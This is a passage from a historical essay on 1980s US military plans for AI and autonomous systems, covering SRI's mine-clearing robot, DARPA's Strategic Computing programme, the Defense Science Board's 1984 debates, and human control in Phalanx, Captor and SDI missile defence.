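The full version would be an armoured vehicle with several kinds of mine detector at the front and a heavy roller behind them to set off mines. When it detected a mine, its program would direct it either to steer around the mine or to destroy it. To destroy a mine, the vehicle would lower a steel-lined cap over it, spray fuel underneath and ignite the mixture at many points at once, so that the shock waves met at the mine and set it off. The detector would then scan the spot again, and if the mine was still there, the vehicle would steer around it. The vehicle would mark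 the safe lane with cones or light sticks as it went.

This second look gives the Mine Clearer a large advantage over the sentry, which cannot take back a shot fired at a friend. If the Mine Clearer fails to destroy a mine, it may detect the failure, and if it mistakes a buried can for a mine, it wastes only some fuel and a little time. Its worst error is to mark a lane as safe when a mine remains in it, because soldiers will follow. SRI therefore required both the detector and the roller to pass over every marked path.

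The division of work between soldier and machine also differed. Soldiers would decide whether to cross the minefield and would switch the vehicle on. The vehicle would then choose its own path and decide what to do about each mine. On ordinary marches between minefields, an operator would steer it by remote control behind another vehicle. SRI gave the dangerous part of the journey to the computer to keep soldiers away from the mines and the enemy guns that usually covered them.

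Brown and colleagues described no way to override the Mine Clearer while it was working. They may have thought an override unnecessary or too obvious to mention.

By 1982 the Army had already begun demonstrating a simpler remote-controlled version. It would throw a line charge, a long string of explosives, across the minefield and detonate it, rather than dealing with mines one at a time. The operator would not need to know where each mine was, which avoided most of the detection problem. The enemy could trace the line of the explosion back to the vehicle and shoot at it, but a delayed fuse would give the vehicle time to move away.

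### Operators and overrides in the other concepts

The Safe Return Controller has the most carefully described override in the plan. This computer would monitor an Army helicopter or aeroplane for signs that the pilot could no longer fly, such as a sudden loss of height. It would announce the problem aloud and give the pilot a certain time to press a button or move a control. If the pilot did nothing, the computer would steady the aircraft, climb away from danger and set the autopilot for a friendly airfield. A pilot who recovered could take back control.

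This is also level 6, and it makes good sense here because the pilot's silence is evidence that the pilot is unconscious, and doing nothing would probably destroy the aircraft. Neither reason applies to a sentry. A driver who doesn't veto a shot may just be busy, and a sentry that holds its fire can still raise the alarm.

SRI kept a person closer to the attack in some other concepts. Two robot observers, one on the ground and one in the air, would find and report targets, but would shine a laser on a target for a guided weapon only on an operator's command. The crew of a tank would control the small armed vehicle that accompanied it, though the vehicle would have some autonomy to reduce radio traffic.

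The tank-seeking charge would have much more autonomy. An infantryman would give it the general direction and type of target. It would then plan its route, find the tank, throw itself onto it and explode. Soldiers could also leave a group of these charges to guard a road far in front of their own position, where the charges would activate themselves later. Brown and colleagues did not mention an override for this mode. The soldiers would decide where to place the charges and what they should attack, as they do with ordinary mines, but a charge might explode before anyone saw the tank.

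For non-lethal work, the team often let the Army decide how to divide tasks between people and machines. Planning programs could refer every choice to a person or run with "total autonomy once goals were given". A system for jamming enemy radio signals could work with any desired level of human participation. The 100 concepts share no common rule about when a person must approve a machine's action. The sentry's override is specific to that design and does not establish SRI's position on armed robots in general.

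### Which machines should the Army choose?

Brown and colleagues mainly recommended research. They called the four possible early starts promising and wanted the Army to prioritize research on navigation and mine detection for the Mine Clearer. But they had examined only ten concepts closely and wanted further studies before anyone decided what to build. They proposed ordering the work with regard to the state of the technology, military need, cost, risk and the likely date of a prototype. The Army had no experience with AI or robots in service, so they advised it to put simple systems into use and learn from them.

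The National Research Council went further towards choosing machines in its 1983 study for the Army. Its report sets out criteria for selecting applications, recommends and prioritizes particular ones, and discusses how the Army should carry them out. The aims in its title, to reduce risk and improve effectiveness, match two of SRI's main reasons for using robots, which were to keep soldiers out of danger and to get more from the soldiers available. Like SRI's plan, the study combined military needs with technical forecasts. More than half of the volume is an appendix on the state of AI and robotics and predictions for their future.

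The Army War College paper of 1982 proposed speeding up the work by having agencies free of the usual research and development bureaucracy pursue the two or three applications ranked highest in tactical importance.

All three held that the Army had to choose among ideas because it could not develop them all at once, but they differed over how and how soon to choose. SRI's figures show the problem with ranking by tactical importance alone. The Light Fighting Sentry came first in the combined list of military benefits, but engineers could not start developing the full version until 2000. The Mine Clearer came third, and a simple version was already under way. An agency told to pursue the most important application might have spent its first years on the sentry's identification problem.

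SRI proposed a broader programme. Its team found that each category of application depended on many technologies, so they wanted research to advance in all of them. The Army would then not have to rely on two or three machines, but it could spend money for years before a soldier received anything useful. The War College's proposal was better suited to producing equipment quickly, provided that the chosen machines were already feasible. With SRI's four early starts, the Army could combine the two approaches by fielding simple machines while the longer research continued.

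The Army's priorities were close to those in the studies. The National Academies' *Assessment of Individual Army Programs* records that the Army put limited resources into selected systems meant to help soldiers survive, increase the strength of its forces, lower running costs and improve training. A remote-controlled mine clearer could serve the first two aims without being able to tell friend from foe.

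## Why did the Pentagon's science advisers disagree about AI in 1984?

While the Army was choosing machines it could field fairly soon, DARPA was preparing a much larger research programme. In its Strategic Computing plan of October 1983, DARPA proposed to develop computers that could interpret pictures, understand speech and reason about changing situations. It estimated the cost at about $600 million over the first five years. A Defense Science Board task force studied the same field and reported in December 1984. Its members agreed that the research was important but disagreed about how soon it would be useful in war, which jobs computers should take over first, and whether robot vehicles would be worth having.

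### DARPA's three test problems

DARPA organised the programme around three military problems, each hard enough to need several new technologies. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the DARPA official Clinton Kelly helped outline problems that suited the research and would interest the armed services. The table shows how DARPA divided the work and how many expert-system rules it expected each problem to need.

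| Test problem | What the computer would do | What people would do | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Plan a route, drive it, identify possible targets and report them | Set the destination, the limits on the route and the task | 6,500 for navigation |
| Pilot's Associate | Monitor the aircraft, detect faults and take over routine jobs | Fly, fight and train the computer to suit them | Several thousand for monitoring the basic flight systems |
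| Battle management for an aircraft-carrier group | Predict the enemy's moves, compare plans and write the orders | Choose a plan | 20,000 |

DARPA's example of the land vehicle was a scout that could travel up to 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would plan its route from a digital map, update the map from its sensors and avoid obstacles. DARPA also listed weapons delivery among the missions for such vehicles, but did not say who would authorise an attack.

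DARPA wanted a vehicle 15,000 times as fast as Moravec's Stanford Cart, which had covered about four metres an hour. The agency estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers could carry out 30 to 40 million. The new computers also had to fit into no more than 15 cubic feet (about 0.4 cubic metres) and run on less than a kilowatt.

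The Pilot's Associate was meant for pilots who had more information and switches than they could handle in combat. DARPA described it as "not replacing but complementing the pilot". It could act on its own if the pilot had arranged this beforehand. For instance, after damage to a wing, it might adjust the controls to the pilot's preferred sensitivity. None of DARPA's examples had it fire a weapon.

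The battle management system would do more of the thinking. In a naval battle it would work like this:

1. The computer displays the positions of enemy and friendly forces, the weather and other information.
2. It suggests what the enemy may intend, ranks the possibilities by likelihood and explains the ranking.
3. It proposes several courses of action and simulates the likely result of each.
4. It compares the results by criteria such as protecting the fleet, damaging the enemy and obeying the rules of engagement.
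5. The commander chooses a course of action.
6. The computer writes the plan, sends it out and checks whether events match its prediction.

The choice at step 5 is at about level 3 or 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with a person firmly in charge. But the commander would choose among options that the computer had built on its own guesses about the enemy. If those guesses did not include the enemy's real intention, the commander would have to notice without the computer's help.

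### What the task force agreed on

The Pentagon's head of research, Richard DeLauer, ordered the study in January 1983. Joshua Lederberg's task force included Robert Everett, president of the engineering organisation MITRE, Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, and Charles Herzfeld, a vice-president of the company ITT. Two retired generals and a retired admiral also took part. The task force was close to the programme it was assessing, because DARPA's director sponsored the study and a DARPA programme manager served as its executive secretary. Some members still criticised DARPA's plan severely.

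The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) lists seven promising applications: autonomous vehicles, battle management, the Pilot's Associate, electronic warfare, ballistic missile defence, warfare simulation and logistics. Members and a few outside colleagues wrote signed appendices about these applications. Each appendix begins with a warning that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole group. Lederberg explained that all the members thought the appendices deserved attention, but none could agree with everything in them.

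In a passage of the joint text about how to introduce new technology, the task force wrote that "computers are decision-aids, not weapons". It argued that commanders would have to help develop computers for their own use, and compared the armed forces to banks, which had first used computers to do clerks' arithmetic and only later found that computers changed how the whole business worked. The task force was not deciding whether a machine could attack by itself, although the quotation looks like a rule against letting computers fire when read alone. One of the signed appendices proposes machines that would attack by themselves.

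The members also agreed on four warnings about DARPA's plan. It would not produce "smart weapons", since it was a plan for developing technology. Its demonstration models would not be ready for military use. Nobody knew exactly how to give a computer the vision, speech understanding or ability to follow a changing battle that the three test problems required. Faster computers would not be enough, because methods of machine intelligence were developing more slowly than the hardware.

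The Defense Science Board task force could not agree on how useful autonomous vehicles would be in combat on land, in the air and under water, and recorded "substantial debate" on the subject. It considered the question outside its instructions and suggested a full study of each type of vehicle.

### From 100 rules to 10,000

To show how far the technology had to go, the task force compared a typical laboratory demonstration with a real life-or-death situation.

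| | Laboratory demonstration | Life or death |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the database | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Rules | 100 | 10,000 |
| Time to respond | 1 day | 1 second |

Suppose that the laboratory program needs a full day, or 86,400 seconds, and that the work grows only in proportion to the number of rules. The battlefield program must then do 100 times as much work in one second, so its computer must be 8.64 million times as fast. The task force could envisage computers at least 10,000 times as fast as existing ones. Even at 10,000 times the speed, programmers would have to make the program 864 times as efficient, and this estimate leaves out the larger database.

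The calculation is crude because a good program can ignore most of its rules and data at any given moment. But a programmer first has to work out what the program can safely ignore, and in a battle, a small detail such as a missing radio signal may matter a great deal.

The rules were also expensive. According to the Defense Science Board, expert systems had until recently cost about $1,000 per rule. At that price, the laboratory program would cost $100,000 and the battlefield program $10 million. The task force also mentioned the possibility of 100,000 rules, which would cost $100 million. It warned that gathering the rules might cost more than all the other hardware and software combined.

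DARPA could afford such a program, since ten million dollars was a small part of its budget. The larger worry is that the cost per rule may rise as a program grows, because new rules can conflict with old ones. For example, somebody who adds a rule about friendly tanks with broken radios must also check every rule that treats radio silence as a sign of an enemy.

According to the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Supercomputer Applications Meeting Minutes* (1983) for July, the technology of the time limited expert systems to about 1,500 rules. The members suspected that the difficulty of getting rules from experts might limit future systems more than computing power would. In May 1984, Brooks wrote to Lederberg that the task force had found only two or three expert systems in operational use.

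In his appendix on battle management, John Cushman, a retired Army lieutenant general, added that there were no real experts in modern war between large air and land forces, because nobody had experienced one. In medicine, by contrast, programmers could question doctors with decades of practice. Cushman proposed creating experts by having commanders fight many realistic simulated battles. Programmers would then question the most successful commanders about how they had won.

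This could produce rules, but only for winning in the simulator. Cushman acknowledged in his other appendix that even the jamming of enemy radios was hard to simulate, because the effects of range, power and terrain were uncertain. A commander might win by exploiting an error in the simulation, and the expert system would then repeat the tactic in a real battle, where it could fail. Simulation is safer for training people, because they can notice that a real battle is different and change their minds.

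### Herzfeld's attack vehicles

Herzfeld and two colleagues, Corwin Osborn and James Rosa, were much more optimistic about machines operating alone. In their appendix to the Defense Science Board's report, they proposed an uncrewed aircraft called the Autonomous Attack Vehicle. It would stay over the battlefield for a long time, find valuable targets and attack them independently. It would carry submunitions, small weapons released from a larger one, to use against people, equipment or armour. It could attack air defences alongside crewed aircraft, or strike the second wave of an invading army far behind the front.

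They also proposed an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft and thought both could be ready to demonstrate by the early 1990s if the services gave them enough priority. On land, they expected a robot scout to travel at up to 60 kilometres an hour within ten years. A later version would carry anti-tank missiles or other weapons and would find, identify and attack targets by itself.

Their main reason was that such machines would spare soldiers and expensive crewed aircraft from enemy fire. A scout that can drive along a road behind enemy lines might also discover an obstacle that an aircraft would miss. A reconnaissance vehicle can provide most of these advantages without authority to fire. If it sends back the position of a tank, an officer can order an attack from a safe distance. An autonomous attack becomes more valuable if the enemy jams the radio link or the target will soon move. Herzfeld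 and his colleagues did not discuss jamming as a reason for autonomous attack.

Their descriptions of the two attack vehicles include no step at which a person approves an attack or can stop one. This is a larger omission than in SRI's design for the Light Fighting Sentry, which included an override. The omission may only reflect the length of the descriptions, which are about a paragraph each.

The date is also hard to reconcile with SRI's estimate that research on telling friend from foe would take until 2000. The tasks differed slightly, because an aircraft looking for tanks far behind enemy lines would meet few friendly soldiers, but it could still meet civilian lorries, ambulances and dummy tanks. Herzfeld and his colleagues expected image-processing programs to identify targets, but did not estimate how often the programs would be wrong.

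They recommended demonstrating a land reconnaissance vehicle and an underwater minelayer before building the attack vehicles. The minelayer would travel hundreds or thousands of nautical miles, operate by itself for a week or more, and lay several dozen mines. They thought undersea vehicles might offer the greatest advantage because the crewed alternative, a submarine, was expensive and available only in small numbers.

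Support for autonomous vehicles within the task force may have depended partly on who attended its meetings. At the August 1983 meeting, members thought they could have a great impact on the military. The Defense Science Board's minutes list Herzfeld as present, but not Everett or Brooks.

### Everett and the lesson of SAGE

Everett set out his objections in a letter to Lederberg dated 5 March 1984, which the Defense Science Board printed in an appendix. He supported further research on computing and expected autonomous vehicles to become very important in military operations someday. "After that I tend to fall off the bandwagon," he wrote. He doubted that AI was the answer to every problem, or that computers 1,000 times as powerful would be particularly helpful yet. He thought people first needed to understand the problems better.

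His main evidence was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the United States had built in the 1950s to defend itself against bombers. A SAGE computer combined reports from many radars into one picture of the air. It tracked more than 100 aircraft, exchanged information with about 60 operators, helped to direct interceptors and kept records, all with fewer than 100,000 instructions a second. DARPA wanted 10 billion instructions a second for its naval battle management system, or at least 100,000 times as many.

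Everett had noticed that people used whatever computing power they had and then asked for more. He would trust engineers with a larger computer if they had already built something useful and needed to track more aircraft with it, but he would lose confidence in them if they claimed that they could do nothing useful with existing equipment.

The test works well for air defence, because radar had already reduced each aircraft to a few numbers, such as its position and speed. It works less well for a vehicle that has to find its way with a camera. Thomas Binford, a vision researcher at Stanford University, estimated at the August meeting of the Defense Science Board's task force that a cruise missile would need to process about 20,000 pixels, the dots that make up a picture, each second. An autonomous aircraft might need to process 100 million. Better understanding could reduce the work done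 on each pixel, but the Stanford Cart had already shown how slow vision was on existing computers, so researchers needed faster computers as well as better methods.

The history of Army command systems fits Everett's argument better. Cushman described a 1961 military film about a computer in a van that would help an Army commander follow a battle. Twenty years later, field commanders had few if any of the aids shown in the film, although computers had improved enormously. Cushman thought SAGE had succeeded because its users took part, technical staff worked beside them, people kept the tasks they did better than computers, and the system developed gradually.

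Everett also thought that in any military command system, the commander rarely deals directly with radar signals or scouts' messages. Computers and staff turn these into a model of the situation, such as a map showing friendly and enemy units, and the commander makes decisions from the model. "Insofar as that model is accurate, we do well," Everett wrote. His point also applies to the officer at the missile battery, whose decision to fire depends on the accuracy of the label on the screen.

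Everett wanted computers to start at the bottom of the military hierarchy. Many people in a war zone kept records, passed on reports, arranged supplies or prepared routine orders. They were expensive to transport and protect, and a fairly simple program might do some of their work. Replacing them would reduce staff more than replacing a few senior experts, and would need less AI. He thought command systems had so far tended to add computer staff without removing any existing staff.

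He was "troubled by the goal of replacing the most expert people" and especially by attempts to improve on their performance. Military plans often go wrong and good units improvise, so he wanted to automate the parts of an activity that people understood well and keep enough people to deal with surprises. He called it "unreasonable and dangerous" to expect AI to solve problems that people did not understand, at least for now. This is a stronger reason for keeping people than robots' poor vision, because better cameras would not remove it.

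But Everett did not want a person to approve everything. In an appendix on electronic warfare, he and James Croke considered a battlefield where up to 5,000 radio and radar signals might start or stop every second. They proposed an expert system to plan the jamming of enemy signals without disrupting friendly ones. Trained people would need to intervene in some parts of the job, but Everett and Croke wanted to limit the time this took. They thought systems that could do this might take several decades to develop.

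Everett thought the services should make much more use of autonomous aircraft, since useful ones already existed. Remotely piloted vehicles needed a radio link that could carry pictures and resist jamming, and putting more intelligence on board would reduce their dependence on it. He called semi-autonomous vehicles a promising use of AI. He was more doubtful about uncrewed tanks. Tanks had crews of four, and engineers were struggling to reduce the crew to three. He asked how they could build a tank for no crew if they could not build a successful one for two people.

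### Brooks and the case for cheap computers

Brooks thought the most useful military computer of the 1990s would be an ordinary one. In his appendix to the Defense Science Board's report, he called for a "super-micro", a microcomputer built around a single processor chip. It would be 10 to 100 times as powerful as the Motorola 68000, a common chip of the time, and the armed forces could put it in weapons, vehicles and offices. Brooks called his proposal "heretical" because it involved neither a giant supercomputer nor a machine built for AI.

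He argued that engineers could certainly build a super-micro, whereas breakthroughs in AI were much less certain. The super-micro could serve in countless applications, and weapons could include it by the early 1990s. Manufacturers were selling about two million personal computers a year, so the armed forces could benefit from falling prices and a huge supply of commercial software. On ships, Brooks and his colleagues had seen computers at least two generations out of date. Officers in the field were already scraping together money for personal computers and finding uses for them.

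Brooks wanted the Pentagon to buy many more of these machines and let units experiment, without imposing common standards too early. One member of the task force formally dissented from this approach to standards. Cushman also wanted commanders to experiment, but with a central body to make sure their systems could work together. Brooks's approach would probably produce more inventions, but neighbouring units' computers might be unable to exchange maps during a battle.

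In his letter of 22 May 1984, Brooks vigorously supported Everett's general views and admitted that he lacked the expertise to argue the military case as persuasively as Everett. He then assessed each of DARPA's three test problems.

He supported the Pilot's Associate and wanted engineers to put a modest version into real aircraft as soon as possible, then improve it after pilots had used it. Philip Shutler, a retired Marine Corps general, and William Shields reached a similar view in their appendix, which ranked possible aircraft applications by difficulty, from help with maintenance to combining information from many sensors in flight. Shutler also proposed a separate expert system to help maintenance officers get the right people, parts and tools to each job, because much of the necessary data already existed.

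Brooks considered the land vehicle "of most doubtful cost-benefit utility, if it could be built". Machine vision fell so far short of what the task required that he saw no credible way to get there. He thought a good research problem had to be ripe as well as challenging, and that this one was not ripe. He directly disagreed with Herzfeld, who wanted to build demonstration vehicles to drive the technology forward.

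Brooks wrote that battle management was also a poor choice, because the commander's mind "should be the last target for replacement". He could not imagine the technology developing on schedule to the point where any sane person would rely on a machine's battle plan. This was somewhat unfair to DARPA, which had left the choice of plan to the commander. But Brooks had a point about the work that came before that choice. DARPA wanted the computer to predict what an enemy would do and to invent a response, which are two of the most expert jobs on a commander's staff.

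Brooks also worried about the effect on science. There were few good AI researchers, and heavy funding might lead a generation of them to spend their careers on problems that nobody could yet solve. But earlier AI funding had helped to produce computer networks, workstations and the programming language LISP, and he judged that these by-products alone justified the expense. He expected similar benefits from DARPA's work on chips and other basic technology.

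Everett and Brooks based their arguments on cost, timing and the limits of machines, and neither objected to autonomous weapons in principle. The Defense Science Board's task force as a whole supported DARPA's use of three problems to drive its research, and Brooks endorsed the joint report as "balanced and careful". The members may have agreed on a common text because a problem can be useful for research even if the finished machine would be a poor purchase for the Army. DARPA went ahead with the programme and spent more than $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks.

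## Where did planners accept machines acting without a person, and who objected?

While the Defense Science Board's task force was debating robot scouts, the US Navy already had weapons that could attack without anyone approving the shot. They worked at sea against a narrow range of targets, and the Navy used them where a person would have been too slow or too far away. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles based on similar reasoning, but on a much larger scale. His proposal led the Senate to consider the question of human control, and many computer scientists publicly opposed the plan.

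### The Phalanx gun and the Captor mine

The Navy began fitting the Phalanx gun to its ships in 1980 as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. Phalanx is a six-barrelled, 20-millimetre gun with its own radars and computer. In automatic mode, it searches for approaching objects, determines which are threats, aims, fires and stops when the threat has gone. The crew decides when to turn automatic mode on and can turn it off.

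This arrangement exists because a person may not have time to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds. An officer who had to find it on a screen, work out what it was and press a button might still be deciding when it hit the ship.

Phalanx's computer tests whether an object is approaching at a certain speed and on a course that could hit the ship, but not whether it is friend or foe. Over open sea in wartime, most objects that pass this test are probably missiles. A friendly aircraft flying low and fast towards the ship might also pass, so the crew has to keep such aircraft away or hold the gun's fire. People therefore do much of the target identification before they switch the gun to automatic.

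The Captor mine, which entered service at about the same time, was a torpedo in a tube anchored to the sea floor. It used sound to detect passing vessels and distinguish submarines from surface ships, and it released the torpedo when a submarine came within range. The torpedo then homed in by itself. The people who laid the mine chose its location, but not its target or the moment of release. The mine worked without an operator because nobody was there to make the decision and radio works very poorly through seawater. Speed was not the main reason, since a mine may wait a long time for a target.

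In today's terms, a Phalanx crew is on the loop, although it may have only seconds to intervene. Captor had no person in the loop once it was in place. SRI's tank-seeking charge would have worked in much the same way on land, but roads carry many more kinds of traffic than the deep sea.

### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

In March 1983, Reagan called for a long-term research programme to eliminate the threat of nuclear ballistic missiles. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which opponents nicknamed "Star Wars". According to the programme plan of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran it, one study team examined what such a defence could do for American and allied security. Another, known as the Fletcher study, planned the technology.

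William Perry, a former head of research at the Pentagon, and the computer scientist Duane Adams worked out what computers would have to do in a missile defence system. Their appendix to the Defense Science Board's 1984 report describes a system with three layers. Weapons in space would attack missiles in the boost phase, while their engines were still burning. Battle stations in space and on the ground would attack the warheads in mid-flight. Interceptors near important targets would attack any remaining warheads as they re-entered the atmosphere. Each layer would be able to operate autonomously, and a battle management system would connect them.

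The boost phase was the most valuable stage for the defence because each missile still carried all its warheads and decoys. The Fletcher panel reportedly assumed an attack by 2,000 missiles, each releasing 10 to 100 or more objects. A defence that failed to intercept the missiles during the boost phase would therefore face at least 20,000 objects, and perhaps 200,000.

It was also the stage with the least time. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, put the limit at about 90 seconds from the detection of a launch, which would leave a minimal human role and virtually no chance for national leaders to make a decision. Perry and Adams wrote that the system would have to respond in seconds and would not get a second chance. Once somebody had enabled it, the computers had to be able to operate without human intervention.

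Perry and Adams also found that the system did not appear to need machine intelligence. Programmers would understand tracking, assigning weapons and checking for hits well enough to program them with conventional methods. AI techniques of the time would have been slower, which was a strong reason to avoid them in the most urgent steps.

In missile defence, planners were ready to let ordinary programs fire individual shots without a person, because there was so little time and a rising missile was fairly easy to recognise. This undermines the common assumption that machines would gain authority to fire as they became more intelligent. SRI's plan for its simpler sentry was closer to that assumption, since it kept a person at the trigger only until computers could tell friend from foe.

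Perry and Adams did see peripheral uses for AI in the system. It might help distinguish warheads from decoys by watching how a missile released them, or help satellites repair themselves over ten years without a human visit. It might also monitor a crisis before any attack and help leaders explore ways to avoid a nuclear exchange. They thought this last use very promising, partly because leaders would have so little chance to consider their options after a launch.

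### Rules of engagement as software

They also suggested putting the rules of engagement into a rule-based program, similar to an expert system. The rules would change over time and with international tension, so programmers would need to be able to revise them without rebuilding the whole system.

Suppose the program fires only if satellites detect at least ten launches from Soviet missile fields within a minute. The defence would correctly hold its fire against a single rocket carrying a satellite, but also against a single nuclear missile that a Soviet crew launched by mistake, which might destroy a city. Lowering the threshold to one launch would stop that missile, but the defence might then shoot down a peaceful rocket, perhaps with people on board.

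Officials would choose the number, so each shot would still depend on a human decision. But they would have to make that decision months earlier, without knowing the circumstances. A president who learned of a single launch could ask whether the Soviet government had announced a space flight, while the program could take an announcement into account only if somebody had thought to include that possibility.

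Human commanders would still have had some part in the battle. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a paper from a research institute that supported the programme, describes a system that would collect sensor reports, pass targets to the weapons and gather more information after the first shots. It would also let commanders manage the system as a whole. A commander might exercise control by switching off one layer or saving interceptors for a later attack, which is different from approving a shot.

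### The Senate asks about the president

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Strategic defense and anti-satellite weapons* (1984) records a hearing on 25 April 1984 at which senators discussed machines acting without a person. One of them, Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts, also wanted technical advice. He and Senator Larry Pressler had asked that the committee receive a background paper on missile defence by the physicist Ashton Carter as soon as possible.

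Roland and Shiman (2002) describe the exchange in *Strategic Computing*, a history that shares its main title with DARPA's plan. Tsongas and Joseph Biden of Delaware asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire its defensive weapons. They also asked whether anyone could realistically notify the president in time for an informed decision. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, dismissed the question as hypothetical. When the senators persisted, he called Tsongas's argument spurious and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you".

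Cooper's answer was poor, because the senators' question followed directly from the proposal to attack missiles in the boost phase. That December, Perry and Adams were much plainer about the issue.

Cooper's irritation at the hearing is weak evidence that DARPA wanted to exclude the president, because he may have been defending a programme he did not believe in. According to Roland and Shiman, he and his superior, Richard DeLauer, doubted that missile defence could work and feared that it would take money from better projects. They helped to move DARPA's missile-defence research into the new organisation, and Cooper later recalled that he had "dumped" as many of these technologies there as he could.

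### What people did during false alarms

The senators' concern had a recent precedent. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles from submarines heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Borning describes what happened next:

1. Officers called NORAD, the command that ran the warning system, which had no sign of any launches.
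2. The screens cleared, then showed an attack by land-based missiles.
3. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started their engines.
4. The senior duty officers at three command posts discussed the evidence and doubted it, because the posts were receiving different information and the numbers followed no logical pattern.
5. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds.

The cause was a faulty chip in a communications computer. The computer constantly sent test messages that looked like attack warnings, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zeros. The messages had none of the standard checks that would have exposed the error.

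The officers took 192 seconds to cancel the alert, more than twice the time a boost-phase defence would have had to act. In November 1979, someone connected a computer running a test tape of a simulated attack to the live warning system, causing a false alarm that lasted six minutes. Borning concluded that neither incident came close to starting a war, mainly because people had time to notice that a computer was wrong.

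This is good evidence for keeping people in the system, but a better program could also have caught the June 1980 fault by checking the messages for errors and comparing the three command posts, all in a fraction of a second. Programmers would have had to anticipate that kind of failure, while the officers could recognise that something looked odd without a rule for it.

Extra time and a human decision do not guarantee a good result either. In 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner more than two hours after it had entered their airspace. If people misidentify an aircraft at the start, they may spend the extra time preparing to attack it.

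It was harder to learn how often warning systems failed outside the United States. Borning cites a paper on accidental nuclear war by V. S. Emelyanov, a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, that discusses American false alarms but doesn't mention whether Soviet systems had any. An American defence official also declined to say whether the US government knew of similar alerts in the Soviet Union. This gap in the record matters because each side could react to the other's alerts. If Soviet forces had seen the American bomber crews preparing and raised their own readiness, American officers might have taken this as confirmation of the false warning.

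### Automatic control only in a crisis

Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the SDIO's director, had a partial answer to the danger of false alarms. He told Congress that important parts of the system could be put under automatic control only during a crisis. A faulty chip would then be much less likely to set off the weapons in peacetime.

This would greatly reduce the time in which an accident could happen. If crises took up ten days a year, the automatic mode would be off for about 97 per cent of the year. A person would also have to decide to turn it on, whereas the 90-second limit otherwise leaves people almost no say.

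Borning objected that a crisis is the worst time for an accidental activation, because people are more ready to believe a warning and unrelated events can seem to form a pattern. His example comes from 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The American military headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet moving towards the Mediterranean. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

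Abrahamson's plan would make accidental activation of the defence less likely over a year, but any accident would come when the other side was most nervous. Whether the plan would make nuclear war less likely depends on how dangerous an accidental activation would be.

Borning accepted that firing a laser at a missile that didn't exist would be less serious than launching a nuclear missile, and might do no harm. But the programme was also considering X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions. Some might have been launched on missiles from submarines when a warning arrived, and Soviet officers might have mistaken them for an attack. Borning was most concerned that the defence would be connected to the rest of the American nuclear forces, so that one mistake could set off other preparations for war.

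### Could anyone test the software?

The objection was about reliability as well as time. If people could not correct the computers during an attack, the programs had to work properly on their first real use. The Fletcher study estimated that the programs would need 6 to 10 million lines of code. Even if programmers left one mistake in every 10,000 lines, the finished system would contain 600 to 1,000 mistakes.

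Perry and Adams called the software "the China Wall of the software world" and warned that, with existing tools, it could take as long to build as the wall had. Thousands of engineers would work on parts of a system that none of them could test completely once it was in place. They proposed automated tools for writing programs and a sophisticated simulator, which would help designers choose between options and later assess the working system.

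The critics had little confidence in simulators, because designers test for the problems they expect. On 5 October 1960, NORAD's computers reported with 99.9 per cent certainty that the United States was under a massive missile attack. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Borning used this case to show why a mathematical proof that a program is correct would not be enough. Such a proof shows that the program meets its specification, but if the specification leaves out the moon, the program can meet it and still report an attack.

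Backup equipment can also create problems. The first space shuttle had four main flight computers running the same software and a fifth running a different program. A fix for a timing error created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would fail to synchronise when the crew switched them on. The fault appeared shortly before the first launch, and NASA postponed the flight. Engineers would not have time to find a similar fault in a missile defence system during an attack.

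The best-known critic of the software was David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an SDIO advisory panel in 1985 and published his reasons. He argued that the programmers could not predict exactly what the enemy's weapons and decoys would do, could not test the system under realistic conditions, and would not have time to repair it during a battle. He also did not think that programs that write other programs, or mathematical proofs of correctness, could make the system trustworthy.

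The SDIO's own advisers, the Eastport Study Group, agreed in a December 1985 response that software was the most important problem in strategic defence. Perry and Adams had expected the programme's feasibility to depend on weapons, sensors, enemy countermeasures, cost and reliability. The Eastport group proposed decentralising the defence by having battle stations work fairly independently, so that the system would not depend on one enormous program to coordinate everything.

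Borning, drawing on Parnas, answered that a station working alone would have to do many of the whole system's jobs, so its program would still be complex. The stations would also still affect one another. They would have to exchange some information to track missiles and pick out warheads. Debris and radiation from a warhead that one station destroyed might confuse another's sensors, and nobody could be sure how this would work without a realistic battle.

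Decentralisation would still have been useful, because the other stations could have carried on if one failed, and engineers could have examined the smaller programs more thoroughly. But it would not have given the public a good reason to trust the whole defence on its first day of use.

How reliable a missile defence must be depends on its purpose. A system that stopped half of the missiles might discourage an attack, because the attacker would not know which half would get through. Reagan's goal was to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and a defence would have to be extremely reliable before a government gave up its own missiles. The *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, a petition that circulated among Berkeley's computer scientists, argued that reliable protection for the population was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and that a more limited defence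 would encourage the Soviet Union to build more weapons.

### Computer scientists and "killer robots"

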